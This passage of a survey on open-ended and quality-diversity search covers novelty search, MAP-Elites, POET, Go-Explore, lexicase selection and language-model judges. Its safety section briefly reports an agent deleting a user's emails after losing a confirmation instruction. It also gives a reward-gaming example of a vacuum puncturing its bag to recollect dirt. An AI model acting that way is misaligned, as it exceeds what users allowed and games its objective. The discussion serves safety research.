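Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune measured goal switching in *Innovation Engines* (2015). They evolved pictures with the kind of network used on Picbreeder, but replaced the human users with a neural network trained to recognise 1,000 classes of object in photographs. MAP-Elites had one cell for each class. The recognition network gave every new picture a confidence score for each class, and the picture became the champion of any class where it beat the existing one. A picture that evolved as a poor water tower could therefore become the best beacon.

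About 18% of new champions were the offspring of a champion from a different class, or nearly nine goal switches per class over a run. The rest were improved versions of their own class's champion. Mouret and Clune report that the combined search also produced higher-scoring pictures in each class than separate searches did. This comparison is more informative than the count of switches, because frequent switches could still lead only to pictures that separate searches would also have found.

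People could recognise many of the pictures, but the classifier's confidence did not reliably indicate which ones. Clune and his colleagues had used the same arrangement in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014) and obtained pictures that the classifier labelled with high confidence, although people saw only abstract patterns. Keeping the best of every kind is of limited use if the score does not measure quality accurately.

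#### Recreating the Skull

Woolley and Stanley (2011) tried 20 times to evolve Picbreeder's Skull by rewarding similarity to it, and failed every time. In *Are quality diversity algorithms better at generating stepping stones than objective-based search?*, Gaier, Asteroth and Mouret (2019) tried again with MAP-Elites. The test is useful because it keeps similarity to the picture as the score, which the 2011 experiment seemed to discredit, but changes which candidates compete with each other.

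Gaier's later thesis compares MAP-Elites with NEAT, the algorithm used in 2011, over 16 runs of each. The target was a copy of the Skull reduced to 28 × 28 pixels. Both algorithms used the same networks and the same ways of altering them. NEAT protects new network structures by letting them compete mainly with similar ones, but it still pushes each group of similar networks toward higher scores.

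For MAP-Elites, Gaier used two features. The first was the number of connections in the network, so small networks did not have to compete with large ones. The second was how unfamiliar the picture looked. To measure this, he periodically trained a second network, an autoencoder, to compress and reconstruct the pictures in the archive. It reconstructed familiar pictures well and unusual ones badly, so he could use the reconstruction error to measure how unusual a picture was.

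MAP-Elites produced a variety of skulls, none a perfect match, and scored clearly higher than NEAT, which produced round blobs. Gaier traced the ancestors of one of the best pictures. Its lineage improved steadily until it reached the kind of blob NEAT got stuck on. That blob then had an odd-looking child that scored worse than the lineage's randomly generated first members. NEAT would probably have discarded the child, but in MAP-Elites it seems to have landed in an empty cell, where it survived, and its descendants eventually scored higher than the blob.

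The same thing happened several more times along the lineage, and each time the score dropped, the lineage had moved to a different cell. A large group of pictures shared one of the low-scoring ancestors. Within a few mutations, that ancestor's descendants had taken over the highest-scoring cells.

Despite what the 2011 result seemed to show, the experiment suggests that visual similarity could be a useful score for this target. It worked reasonably well for comparing pictures of the same kind, but badly for pictures of different kinds. The evidence is thin, though. Gaier analysed only the Skull in depth and traced only a few successful lineages, although a few individual runs on other targets gave similar results. He calls the study preliminary and says it would take an analysis of the whole population to tell how much of the progress came from goal switches and how much from ordinary improvement.

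### POET: switching between tasks

In these experiments, people fixed the list of cells before the search began. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (2019) extends goal switching to tasks that the algorithm generates during the search. POET keeps a set of obstacle courses and pairs each with a neural network that controls a two-legged walker in a two-dimensional simulation. The first course is flat ground, and later ones can have gaps, stumps, stairs and rough surfaces.

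POET alternates between three operations. First, it creates new courses by altering ones on which the walkers already do fairly well, and it admits only those that are neither too easy nor too hard for the current walkers, favoring the most novel. Second, it trains each walker on its own course. Third, at regular intervals, it tries walkers from other courses on each course, sometimes after a little extra training, and replaces the current walker if another scores higher. This third operation is again goal switching, with courses in place of cells.

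In the 2019 experiments, training on a harder task helped a walker with an easier one. The walker on flat ground had learned to move on its knees, which worked well enough that further training did not get it to stand. POET moved a copy to a course with small stumps, where kneeling was a handicap, and the copy learned to walk upright. When POET brought it back to flat ground, the copy outperformed the original. Someone designing a series of lessons for flat ground probably wouldn't include stumps.

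The researchers then tried to train walkers directly, with the same training method, on difficult courses that POET had generated and solved. A walker needed 230 points to solve a course. On three courses that each featured one type of obstacle, the best of five direct attempts scored between 13.6 and 39.6. The walkers had learned to move forward and then stop before the first serious obstacle, because falling carried a 100-point penalty.

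In a stronger comparison, the walkers trained on a series of courses that gradually became more like the target, with as much training as POET had used. This helped on easier targets but did not solve the hardest ones. The transfers also seem to have been essential. POET attempted roughly 19,000 in each of three runs, and about half replaced the existing walker. When the researchers switched transfers off, POET no longer solved any courses in the hardest category.

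The comparison with direct training has a weakness that also affected the Picbreeder experiment. The targets were courses that POET had already solved, so POET could not fail. Nobody chose a hard course beforehand and tested both methods on it, and POET cannot be aimed at a particular course. The test with transfers switched off avoids this problem because both versions generated their own courses, so it is better evidence that solutions from one task served as stepping stones to another.

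### Go-Explore: returning before exploring

Some tasks are difficult because the score hardly ever changes. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to climb ladders, jump over a skull and fetch a key before earning any points. Random play almost never gets that far, so an algorithm that learns from points has almost nothing to learn from.

Before 2019, a common remedy was to give the player a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. Adrien Ecoffet, Joost Huizinga and colleagues argued in *Go-Explore* (2019) that this approach loses stepping stones in two ways. The bonus for a place runs out as the player visits it, so a player that leaves a promising area half explored may have no reason to return. And even a player that tries to return usually takes random actions on the way, which in a dangerous game can kill it before it arrives.

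Go-Explore deals with both problems by storing the places it has reached. It shrinks each screen to a greyscale image of 11 × 8 pixels and treats screens that look the same at that size as one cell. For each cell, its archive keeps a saved game state and the moves that led there. It then chooses a cell, restores the saved game, and explores from there with random moves. It adds new cells to the archive and replaces a known cell's entry if the latest route earned more points or was shorter. Once this phase has found a high-scoring route, a second phase trains a neural network to play it reliably when the game includes some randomness.

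On Montezuma's Revenge, the trained networks averaged more than 43,000 points, nearly four times the previous best. When the researchers defined the cells by features they knew to be important, such as the player's position, the room and the number of keys held, the average rose to more than 650,000. On Pitfall, this version averaged almost 60,000 points, while earlier algorithms that learned without human demonstrations had not scored above zero.

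Go-Explore had an advantage over its competitors because it could restore saved games, which is possible in a simulator but not for a robot in a real building. In a 2021 follow-up, *First return, then explore*, the same group trained a network to return to stored cells by playing, and this version also beat earlier results on both games. So the benefit came from remembering promising places and returning to them before exploring further, and restoring saved games was a convenience.

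The large gain from better cells is good evidence that an archive can make excellent use of knowledge about which differences matter. But people supplied that knowledge, and much of the highest score depends on it, so the gain is harder to interpret.

### How novelty and fitness can interfere

All four systems compare scores only within a cell or a task. *Discovering Evolutionary Stepping Stones through Behavior Domination* (Meyerson and Miikkulainen, 2017) shows that adding novelty and fitness together can discard the stepping stones that novelty was supposed to protect.

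The example has four candidates and room for only three. A single number describes each candidate's behaviour. Novelty is the average distance to the two nearest neighbours, and the combined score is fitness plus novelty, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1 within the current group. Candidate D's behaviour is 21 in the first case and 22, one step further out, in the second.

| Candidate | Behaviour | Fitness | Combined score with D at 21 | Combined score with D at 22 |
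|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| B | 10 | 11 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| C | 11 | 10 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| D | 21 or 22 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the first case the search deletes C, which is sensible because C is almost the same as B and slightly worse. In the second case it deletes A, the only candidate at its end of the range, and keeps the near-duplicates. The remaining behaviours span 12 units, compared with 21 in the first case.

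A's novelty is 10.5 in both cases, but D's move raised the highest novelty in the group from 10.5 to 11.5, so A's share of the rescaled total fell. C gained a little because its neighbour D was further away. D's small gain in novelty at one end therefore caused the search to lose A, the only member of the group at the other end. Meyerson and Miikkulainen show that the same thing happens in two more sophisticated methods, including novelty search with local competition.

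Their solution is to compare candidates in pairs. With f for fitness and d for the distance between behaviours, candidate x dominates candidate y if

f(x) − f(y) ≥ w × d(x, y),

where w determines how much difference in behaviour offsets a lack of fitness. A weak candidate is safe as long as every stronger one is sufficiently far away, and no candidate can lose that protection because another moves away from it. If w is 1.2 in the example, none of the four dominates another. Their algorithm then breaks the tie by removing the less fit of the two most similar candidates, which is C in both cases.

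MAP-Elites fits the same scheme if the distance between two candidates is zero when they share a cell and infinite when they don't. The fitter of two candidates in the same cell then always dominates the other, and candidates in different cells never dominate each other.

Meyerson and Miikkulainen tested the idea on an artificial landscape with a series of regions, each with three branches. Combining candidates from the tips of two branches leads to the next, more valuable region. The third branch scores higher than either but does not lead to another region. After 10,000 steps, the best fitness averaged 22.4 over ten runs for their algorithm, 6.5 for novelty search, 6.0 for novelty search with local competition, and 2.6 for search by fitness alone. They built the landscape to contain useful stepping stones, so the result is little evidence of how often real problems have this structure.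 It does show that a search can collect stepping stones and still lose them because of how it ranks candidates.

### Who chooses the features

Quality diversity depends heavily on how the designer defines the kinds. Supporters of novelty search criticised graded tasks because designers had to know the stepping stones in advance. MAP-Elites is open to a similar criticism, because the designer must know which differences are worth preserving. The benefit disappears if the designer chooses the wrong features, as it did for the archive that sorted bit strings by their first bit.

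According to *Quality Diversity*, a behaviour description helps when it is aligned with the score, meaning that looking for new behaviours also tends to lead to better ones. A robot's final position in a maze is well aligned. Two signs of alignment are that candidates with the same behaviour have similar scores and that the best scores in neighbouring regions are similar.

People often want variety in features that are not aligned with the score. A designer may want robots with different numbers of legs, although adding legs doesn't in itself make a robot walk better. Quality diversity often copes with such features because solutions improve through competition within each cell. But *Quality Diversity* reports that in sufficiently deceptive mazes, poorly aligned features can prevent the search from finding the best solutions.

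The units used to measure behaviour can also affect how well a search performs. In Meyerson and Miikkulainen's branching landscape, behaviour was a sum of two coordinates, with the first multiplied by a stretching factor. When they raised the factor from 100 to 10,000, the average best fitness of their main algorithm fell from 22.4 to 9.6, about the same as novelty search. A version that adjusted w during the search did better, reaching 15.7. Meyerson and Miikkulainen describe choosing good features automatically as an open problem.

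One way to address these failures is to use several behaviour descriptions at once. *Quality Diversity* reports experiments that added an aligned description to drive the search while still collecting candidates by the features the experimenter cared about. This overcame some of the failures, but it works only if the experimenter can think of an aligned description.

Another reply is to let a machine learn the features. Gaier's measure of unfamiliarity needed no knowledge of skulls, and Coiffard and colleagues take this approach further with a method that learns features from a robot's sensor data. Innovation Engines took its 1,000 kinds from a classifier that had learned them from labelled photographs. These methods reduce how much knowledge people must supply for each new problem, but they do not remove the choice of features. An autoencoder separates pictures by whatever helps it reconstruct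 them, and a classifier by the labels in its training data, so neither is guaranteed to separate stepping stones from dead ends.

### Language models as judges

Learned features can show that something is different without showing whether the difference is interesting. A task generator could produce "collect two pieces of wood", "collect three pieces of wood" and so on forever, and each task would be new. In *OMNI* (2023), Jenny Zhang, Joel Lehman and colleagues proposed using a language model to judge which new tasks are interesting. Nobody has managed to write down a formula for interestingness, but they reasoned that a model might be able to judge it because language models are trained on a great deal of human writing about what people find worthwhile.

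OMNI selects training tasks for an artificial agent by two criteria. The agent must be making measurable progress on the task, which rules out tasks that are already easy or still impossible. A language model, given a list of the tasks the agent already does well, must also classify the new task as worth learning. In simulated worlds with many trivial and impossible tasks, agents trained this way learned more of the worthwhile tasks than agents trained on random tasks or on tasks chosen by learning progress alone.

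OMNI chose from tasks that people had defined. Its successor, *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), has a language model write the code for new simulated environments, including the code that checks for success. A model then compares each proposal with the most similar ones in the archive and rejects it if it is not interestingly different. Herbie Bradley, Andrew Dai and colleagues applied the idea to creative writing in *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (2023), where a language model judges both the quality of a text and its kind. The experimenter can then name a feature such as tone or genre in plain words instead of devising a way to measure it. Researchers have also combined such archives with language models that write and improve programs, where the main question is whether the archive helps enough to be worth keeping.

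These judges are hard to evaluate because few tasks have a human record to compare them with. Picbreeder does have one, and Earle and colleagues used it for this comparison in 2026. In their replication, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a vision-language model, replaced each user. It received 100 pictures from the archive, chose one to branch or started afresh, selected parents for 20 generations, and published a picture with a title. Other copies of the model rated the published pictures from 1 to 5. Each version of the experiment ran for 2,000 sessions and had six repeats.

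Earle and colleagues measured how well each collection covered a list of 1,824 common objects, how much its pictures differed visually, and how much their captions differed in meaning. Higher numbers are better.

| Who made the choices | Common objects | Visual variety | Variety of captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picbreeder's users | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 |
| The model, standard version | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 |
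| The model with 1,000 personalities | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 |
| Random choices | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 |

The standard version came close to the human collection in its coverage of common objects, which suggests that the model could recognise a promising picture and refine it. But it did hardly better than random choices on variety. It tended to branch repeatedly from the same few pictures, and it clearly favoured some pictures even when Earle and colleagues filled the archive with noisier and more varied ones. This is a serious fault in a model that selects stepping stones, because the archive is meant to preserve options that do not look like the current favourite.

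When the model could see its ten previous steps, it published a large number of near-identical soda-can lids, although a longer memory of its own choices might have been expected to reduce repetition. The project's website, *The AI Picbreeder Experiment*, has a recording of one such run in which every image in the top-rated list is a lid with a perfect score of 5. Gemini 3 Pro, a newer model, did worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro and developed stronger fixations, so more capable models may not automatically solve this problem.

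Variety improved when Earle and colleagues gave the model a different personality in each session, drawn from a list of up to 1,000. One personality, for example, looked for the dry red of terracotta clay. With all 1,000 personalities, the captions were slightly more varied than those for the human collection. But 10 to 20% of the pictures in that archive were busy grey patterns that people could not interpret. Earle and colleagues compare these to the pictures that fooled the image classifier in 2014. They suspect that many personalities reworked the same pictures until each picture suited several preferences at once, and that such pictures also fit many different captions.

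The model that judged the pictures and the model that measured their variety therefore seem to share a weakness. A search that rewards what a model rates as interesting can end up with things that only a model would rate that way. This is another form of deception, in which the model's ratings are the misleading score. Earle and colleagues recommend using people as judges again, in controlled studies, to check the measures. For now, language models seem more useful for filtering out trivial variations, as in OMNI, than for fully replacing the taste of Picbreeder's users.

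## The case for staying with the score

The third group of researchers accepts that greedy search gets stuck, but blames badly written scores. In the hard maze, for example, the fitness function measured only a robot's straight-line distance from the goal, while novelty search used both coordinates of the robot's final position. A search that pursued the objective using both coordinates might also succeed, without rewarding novelty or storing old candidates.

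Boldi and Spector (2023), in *Can the Problem-Solving Benefits of Quality Diversity Be Obtained*, object that most tests of quality diversity on deceptive problems compare it with a search that uses only a total score, although quality diversity also uses several features of each candidate. They argue that it should be compared with multi-objective optimisation, which pursues several scores without adding them up. In a maze, horizontal and vertical distance from the goal could be two separate scores, so a robot that ends directly below the goal would be worth keeping even if it is still far away. The population stays varied because candidates can do well on different scores, without any reward for variety itself.

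### How lexicase selection works

Many methods for handling several objectives fail when there are dozens. Lexicase selection, which Spector introduced in 2012, works better with that many.

1. Put the sub-goals in random order.
2. Keep only the candidates with the best result on the first sub-goal.
3. Among those, keep only the best on the next sub-goal, and continue down the list.
4. Stop when one candidate is left. If several are left at the end of the list, pick one at random.

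For the next parent, it starts again with the whole population and a new random order. Suppose three programs each face four tests.

| Program | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 | Total passed | Chance of being chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | pass | pass | pass | fail | 3 | 3/4 |
| B | pass | pass | fail | fail | 2 | 0 |
| C | fail | fail | fail | pass | 1 | 1/4 |

C has the lowest total, but it wins whenever test 4 comes first, so it produces a quarter of the offspring. B never wins, because A passes every test that B passes, plus test 3. Like the cells in MAP-Elites, the tests help a weak candidate survive alongside a stronger one of a different kind, but here the objective defines the kinds, and the search keeps only its current population.

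Splitting the score does not help if every part of it is misleading. In the trap function, any string other than the goal scores one less than its number of 0s. The natural split gives each bit its own sub-goal, which rewards a 0. The string of all zeros then scores best on every sub-goal, and lexicase selection picks it every time until the search finds the goal. The method needs sub-goals on which different candidates do best.

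Too much disagreement between sub-goals could also be a problem, since progress on one may undo progress on another. *On the Robustness of Lexicase Selection to Contradictory Objectives* (2024) uses a mathematical model and finds that lexicase selection tolerates contradictory sub-goals surprisingly well if the population is a suitable size. A common variant, which also keeps candidates that are nearly the best on each sub-goal, seems to tolerate them less well.

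### Knight's tours and mazes

In *Objectives Are All You Need*, Boldi, Ding and Spector (2023) compared lexicase selection with MAP-Elites, giving both the same number of evaluations and the same mutations. They did not include novelty search. They ran each method ten times per task and split the score into 1, 4, 16 or 64 parts.

One task was the knight's tour, in which a chess knight must visit all 64 squares exactly once. The score was the number of squares visited before the first illegal move. This score is deceptive because a tour that misses a single square may have little in common with a complete one. Boldi and colleagues split the score by dividing the board into regions and counting the visited squares in each. With four regions, each part of the score ran from 0 to 16. Performance improved with the number of parts, and lexicase selection found longer tours than MAP-Elites when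 the score was split into 16 or 64 parts.

A robot in a deceptive maze earned points at each moment for moving closer to the goal, and the researchers totalled the points separately for each region of the maze. The search that used only the overall total never solved the maze, but MAP-Elites and all the searches that used the regional totals did. The searches with regional totals solved it sooner than MAP-Elites and also reached a higher sum of best scores across all cells, which MAP-Elites is designed to raise.

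These results are promising, but the knight's tour comparison may have put MAP-Elites at a disadvantage. Its behaviour description was the knight's final square, which is little help in judging whether a tour is worth developing.

A supporter of archives could also object that scoring each region separately gives the search information about where the robot has been, and location is a good behaviour description in a maze. Boldi and colleagues tested a split by time instead, dividing each trial into equal periods and totalling the points for each. In the deceptive maze, this worked about as well as scoring by region.

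Lexicase selection can favor a robot that takes a detour even when its total score is lower. Suppose one robot gains 10 units in the first quarter of its trial by heading into a dead end, where it stays. Another loses 5 units in the first quarter by backing away from the goal, then gains 8 in the second and stops. Their totals are 10 and 3, so an ordinary search selects the first robot. Lexicase selection instead compares them one quarter at a time, in random order, until one does better. They tie in the last two quarters, so the result depends on whether the first or second quarter comes earlier in that order, and the robot that took the detour is selected half the time.

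The split by time worked less well when the aim was to fill the maze with energy-efficient robots rather than to reach one goal. The designer then had to choose sub-goals again, to match the kind of variety wanted.

Lehman and Stanley ended their 2011 paper by advising readers to abandon their highest goals in order to achieve them. Boldi and colleagues propose splitting the goals into smaller ones instead. Lehman and Stanley had already considered this and accepted that a search stuck on one objective can sometimes progress on another, but they cited work showing that splitting an objective can make a problem harder as well as easier. Splitting does not help with the trap function.

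The two sides are closer than they appear. Lexicase selection works partly by choosing some candidates with low total scores as parents, as advocates of stepping stones recommend. Its success is evidence that a search can do this without a permanent archive or a separate behaviour description, not that low-scoring candidates are useless.

Even lexicase selection's elaborate filtering may be unnecessary in some settings. In *Was Tournament Selection All We Ever Needed?*, Geiger, Briesch and colleagues (2025) compared it with tournament selection, which draws a few candidates at random and breeds the one with the best total score. They used both methods to evolve formulas that fit a set of data, and in some versions they scored each generation on a random tenth of the training data. In those versions, tournament selection performed about as well as lexicase selection and ran considerably faster.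 Its populations also became more varied, presumably because a formula that is mediocre overall can score well on one generation's sample. The sampling helped most on larger problems and made results somewhat worse on a small one.

This work has continued with language models. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot LLM-Generated Parent Selection in Genetic Programming for Symbolic Regression* (2026) evaluates selection rules that language models write, and *Automating Parent Selection Configuration in Genetic Programming with Agentic AI* (2026) uses AI agents to configure selection.

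### Partial rewards, curricula and restarts

Other remedies also keep the objective, but they ask for different kinds of knowledge from the designer.

#### Partial rewards

The most direct remedy is to add points for steps toward the goal. Suppose the designer adds two points for every 1 in the trap function. Each new 1 loses one point under the old rule but gains two from the addition, so the score rises all the way to the goal. For twenty bits, a greedy search that flips one random bit at a time needs 20 × H₂₀, or about 72, flips on average from all zeros. The archive sorted by count needed 1,111. Knowing which way to go therefore reduces the flips needed by a factor of about 15 here, but a designer who knows that every 1 is good already knows that the answer is all ones.

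In less trivial problems, a designer may know some useful steps without knowing the solution. In a well-known experiment, digital organisms evolved a complex function only when simpler functions also earned rewards. Defenders of novelty search have their best answer to partial rewards in a distinction from Kistemaker and Whiteson's *Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search* (2011). Writing partial rewards requires knowing how each feature of behaviour affects fitness, whereas setting up novelty search requires knowing only which features affect it.

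#### Curricula

A curriculum trains a candidate on an easy version of the task, then uses the result as the starting point for a harder version. This avoids the early stage where every candidate scores zero. The designer has to know which versions are easier, when to move on, and whether the skill learned on one version will help with the next.

Lehman and Stanley object that the designer then supplies the stepping stones by hand. Difficulty may also be a poor guide to which stepping stones matter, since POET's kneeling walker learned to stand only on a harder course. A better curriculum might have succeeded where the one tested failed on POET's hardest courses, but the designer would have had to find it.

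#### Restarts

Restarting requires the least knowledge of the problem. The search runs until it stops improving, begins again somewhere else, and keeps the best result from all attempts. This works if a reasonable share of starting points lead to the goal. In the trap function, that share is at most about one in five with five bits and at most about one in 50,000 with twenty.

The hard maze gives a rough estimate of how many evaluations restarts would take in a less artificial problem. Fitness-based search solved the maze in 3 of 40 runs, each with up to 250,000 evaluations. At that rate, one success would take about 13 runs, or somewhat over 3 million evaluations. Novelty search would take about 42,000 on average, including the occasional failed run.

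Stopping unsuccessful runs earlier would narrow the gap. Lehman and Stanley report that little changed after the first 75,000 evaluations. If all three successes came by then, restarting at that point would take about a million evaluations per success, still some 24 times as many as novelty search. Three successes are too few for a precise ratio, but restarts alone would probably not have reversed the result.

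Simulated annealing sometimes accepts a lower score, which lets a search escape an occasional local optimum without starting over. It may still fail when most routes lead to a dead end.

### Where novelty search does worse

Supporters of the score can also point to problems on which novelty search does badly. Jundt and Helmuth (2019) provide the most direct comparison in *Comparing and Combining Lexicase Selection and Novelty Search*. They evolved programs to solve exercises like those in introductory programming courses, each with at least 100 test cases. For novelty search, they described a program's behaviour by its list of outputs on those tests. They also combined the two methods by giving lexicase selection two sub-goals per test, one for a correct output and one for an output that few other programs produced.

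The table gives the number of successful runs out of 100, with 300 generations per run. A run counted as successful only if its solution also passed tests that were not used during evolution.

| Problem | Lexicase | Mixture | Tournament | Novelty search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror Image | 87 | 100 | 45 | 72 |
| Replace Space With Newline | 58 | 71 | 15 | 0 |
| Vector Average | 43 | 35 | 14 | 0 |
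| Last Index of Zero | 29 | 35 | 4 | 1 |
| Total for nine problems (900 runs) | 269 | 278 | 83 | 73 |

Novelty search solved only two of the nine problems, and nearly all its successes were on one of them. Its populations were extremely varied, but the variety rarely led to solutions. Jundt and Helmuth explain that a list of 100 strings or whole numbers can be different in too many ways without being good. Even 100 yes-or-no answers allow more than 10³⁰ different lists, and each run tried only about 300,000 programs, so novelty search could keep finding new but useless behaviours indefinitely.

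The number of possible behaviours does not fully explain these results. Novelty search beat tournament selection on Mirror Image, which has yes-or-no answers. But novelty search also coped with the hard maze when 400 numbers described each robot's behaviour. Walls limit a robot's movements there, and successive positions on its path are close together. A program that prints text has few such limits.

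Kistemaker and Whiteson offer a more general account. They define a candidate's descendant fitness probability as the chance that its descendants reach a given fitness after a given number of generations. A good behaviour description groups candidates whose descendants have similar prospects. If it separates them, the search explores the same possibilities twice, and if it groups candidates with very different prospects, the search can miss stepping stones, as it did in the hard maze when fitness alone described behaviour. Their experiments with mazes and an artificial problem largely supported this account. However, researchers cannot use it to design a description, because anyone who could calculate these probabilities would already have solved the problem.

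Very detailed descriptions also make the novelty formula less reliable. *BR-NS* (2021) notes that as the number of dimensions grows, a point's nearest and furthest neighbours often end up at almost the same distance. The average distance to the nearest neighbours is then a poor guide to which candidates are unusual.

Studies of other tasks found similar problems. *When Novelty Is Not Enough* (Cuccu and Gomez, 2011) used a task with many more possible solutions than the early mazes and found that selecting for novelty alone did no better than selecting for fitness. *Novelty Search in Competitive Coevolution* (2014) tested two populations that evolved against each other. When both were selected for novelty, they reached lower fitness because too much of the search went to poor behaviours. A population selected for novelty did better when its opponents were selected for fitness, because competing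 with strong opponents pushed it toward better solutions.

A common remedy is to reward fitness as well. *Generic Behaviour Similarity Measures for Evolutionary Swarm Robotics* (2013) uses a weighted sum of the two, with a weight that the experimenter chooses. This directs the search toward promising regions, although Meyerson and Miikkulainen showed that such sums can discard stepping stones. Jundt and Helmuth's mixture avoids adding the scores, and it was most useful in long runs. With 1,000 generations, it succeeded in 562 of 1,000 runs across ten problems, against 464 for lexicase selection alone. It was significantly better on five problems and worse on one. Lexicase selection found most of its solutions in the first 500 generations, while the mixture kept finding them until the end.

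Defenders of novelty search can answer that these experiments used poor behaviour descriptions. Jundt and Helmuth accept that a more careful description might help, but they had no obvious candidate. Lehman and Stanley built a maze without outer walls to expose this weakness in novelty search, and fitness-based search did no better there, so the failure of novelty search does not mean that the score would succeed. Another answer is to reward novelty only in candidates that meet a minimum standard. This shrinks the space to explore, but the designer has to choose a standard that does not exclude the stepping stones.

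### What an archive costs

Even with well-chosen cells, a search that keeps an archive spends much of its effort on dead ends. MAP-Elites, as *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume* describes it, chooses parents uniformly from the archive, so each candidate's share of the offspring falls as the archive fills. Four features with ten intervals each make 10,000 cells. Suppose the archive is full, only one occupant is a useful stepping stone, and one in a hundred of its altered copies leads to an improvement. The search will need a million trials on average to find that improvement, compared with 100 for a search that uses only that occupant as a parent.

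Supporters of the archive reply that nobody knows which parent is the right one, and that greedy search may have discarded it. They can also select some cells more often than others, but that requires judging which candidates are promising, and the archive was meant to make that judgement unnecessary.

Storage is a smaller problem. With a population of 250 and an archive of 10,000, novelty search makes about 2.6 million comparisons per generation. Lehman and Stanley point out that running the candidates usually takes longer than comparing them. They also tried limiting the archive to 250 entries by deleting the oldest. Novelty search still solved the hard maze in all 40 runs, in an average of 38,324 evaluations, not significantly different from the original result. A limit can cause trouble on other tasks, because a search that deletes too many entries may keep returning to the same behaviours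 as if they were new.

It is also hard to know when to give up. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2025) mentions FunSearch, a system that uses a language model to write programs and stores the promising ones. FunSearch took about a million iterations to find a useful new method for packing items into bins. We can't tell from that number, large as it seems, how many iterations a search without an archive would have needed. Only tests with equal budgets can settle that, and researchers have since run some with language models.

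### Safety and predictability

Another argument for a fixed objective is that it makes a search easier to predict and control. Some supporters of open-ended search also make this argument, including two who helped develop its methods. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, distinguish what the experimenter wants, what the algorithm rewards, and what the resulting agents try to do. In ordinary search, the first two are usually close, as when someone who wants an accurate classifier rewards accuracy. In open-ended search, the reward is a guess about which conditions might eventually produce something valuable, so the experimenter shapes the result less directly.

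Ecoffet and colleagues use biological evolution to illustrate how far the results of an open-ended search can diverge from what it selects for. Evolution favours survival and reproduction, but it produced humans, who have their own desires and use birth control. An observer who knew only what evolution favours would have had difficulty predicting this. Deliberate interventions have had mixed results. Breeders produced tame foxes within 30 generations, but cane toads released in Australia to control pests became a serious pest themselves.

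Sheth and colleagues turn the worry about prediction into a formal argument. They write Rₜ(A) for the harm that an observer at time t expects from a future product A, and call the product acceptably safe if this is no more than some limit ε. A safety check made at time t is inadequate if one product meets the limit but a later one does not:

Rₜ(Aₜ′) ≤ ε and Rₜ(Aₜ*) > ε, with t < t′ < t*.

By definition, the products of an open-ended process keep getting harder to predict from what an observer knew earlier, so approving the early ones does little to guarantee that later ones will be acceptable. This is a good argument for repeated checks, but it does not show that the later products will be harmful, since unpredictable products can be harmless.

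Their examples from deployed systems are less convincing. In one, an agent running on OpenClaw, a platform for AI agents, lost an instruction to ask for confirmation and began deleting a user's emails. The incident is evidence that long-running agents need better oversight, but it is hardly a case of search without a goal, because the agent was still pursuing the task it had been given.

The usual reply is that a fixed score is not safe either, because a search can raise it in ways nobody intended. Ecoffet and colleagues describe a robot vacuum cleaner, rewarded for the dirt it collects, that might puncture its bag and collect the same dirt forever. A powerful system pursuing a slightly wrong objective could do much more damage. Knowing the score helps people predict which results a search will favour, but not how it will reach those results. This reply weakens the case for the score, but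 it does not make open-ended search any easier to check.

Hughes and colleagues, who advocate open-ended search, regard solving these safety problems as a minimum requirement for any open-ended system worth building. Sheth and colleagues suggest limiting exploration to behaviours close to those already known to be safe, or limiting how much more complex each new product can be. Both measures would make the search more predictable, but they could also exclude the strange intermediate finds that an archive is supposed to preserve.

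Researchers could use harmless settings to measure how severe this trade-off is. Ecoffet and colleagues propose copying a search partway through and running the copies with different random choices to see how far their results diverge. They also suggest a test based on Innovation Engines, in which the search must find good pictures for one list of classes without ever producing a good one for a forbidden list.

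## Do successful lineages pass through worse ancestors?

Whether a search should keep an archive or select only by score depends partly on how often successful lineages include a candidate that scored worse than its parent. If they rarely do, the search loses little by discarding such candidates. Fossils are poor evidence on this because most intermediate forms are missing. Simulated evolution, frozen bacteria and automated research systems leave much better records.

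Even with a complete record, we can't tell from a dip in the score whether the low-scoring ancestor gave its descendants something they needed or the lineage succeeded in spite of it. This is true of the odd ancestors of Picbreeder's best pictures and of the two dips in the best lineage of the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system of AI coding agents that modify their own code. To find out, researchers have to remove the dip and see whether the lineage still succeeds.

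### Evolving a logic function

Lenski, Ofria and colleagues published the best-known experiment of this kind in 2003, in *The evolutionary origin of complex features*. They used Avida, a simulated world in which small computer programs copy themselves, occasionally with errors, and compete for processing time. The ancestral program was 50 instructions long and could only copy itself.

A program ran faster, and so reproduced faster, if it performed any of nine logic functions on strings of 32 bits. The two easiest functions each doubled its speed, and the hardest, EQU, multiplied it by 32. EQU compares two strings and returns a 1 wherever their bits match and a 0 wherever they differ. Programs had only one logical instruction, NAND, which returns a 0 only if both inputs are 1, and they had to use it at least five times to compute EQU.

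Lenski and colleagues ran 50 populations of 3,600 programs each, and 23 evolved EQU. They examined one of those 23 in detail, counting a step whenever an offspring on the winning line differed genetically from its parent. EQU appeared at step 111. Of those 111 steps, 45 raised fitness, 48 left it unchanged and 18 lowered it.

Most of the harmful steps were slight. Fifteen of them cut fitness by less than 3% and may have spread only because beneficial mutations arose soon afterwards and carried them along. Harmful mutations that spread this way can be common. In the RNA simulations of Cowperthwaite and colleagues, initially harmful mutations accumulated nearly as fast as initially beneficial ones, yet adaptation continued. The number of harmful steps on a line is therefore a poor estimate of how many of them helped.

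Two of the 18 mutations cut fitness by more than half. One disrupted copying, and the next mutation on the line repaired the damage. The other, at step 110, destroyed the program's ability to perform NAND as a rewarded function. Only two programs ever had this genotype, but the next step on the line produced EQU. When Lenski and colleagues undid the step-110 mutation in the first program that could perform EQU, the program lost EQU, which showed that the function depended on a mutation that had been very harmful when it appeared.

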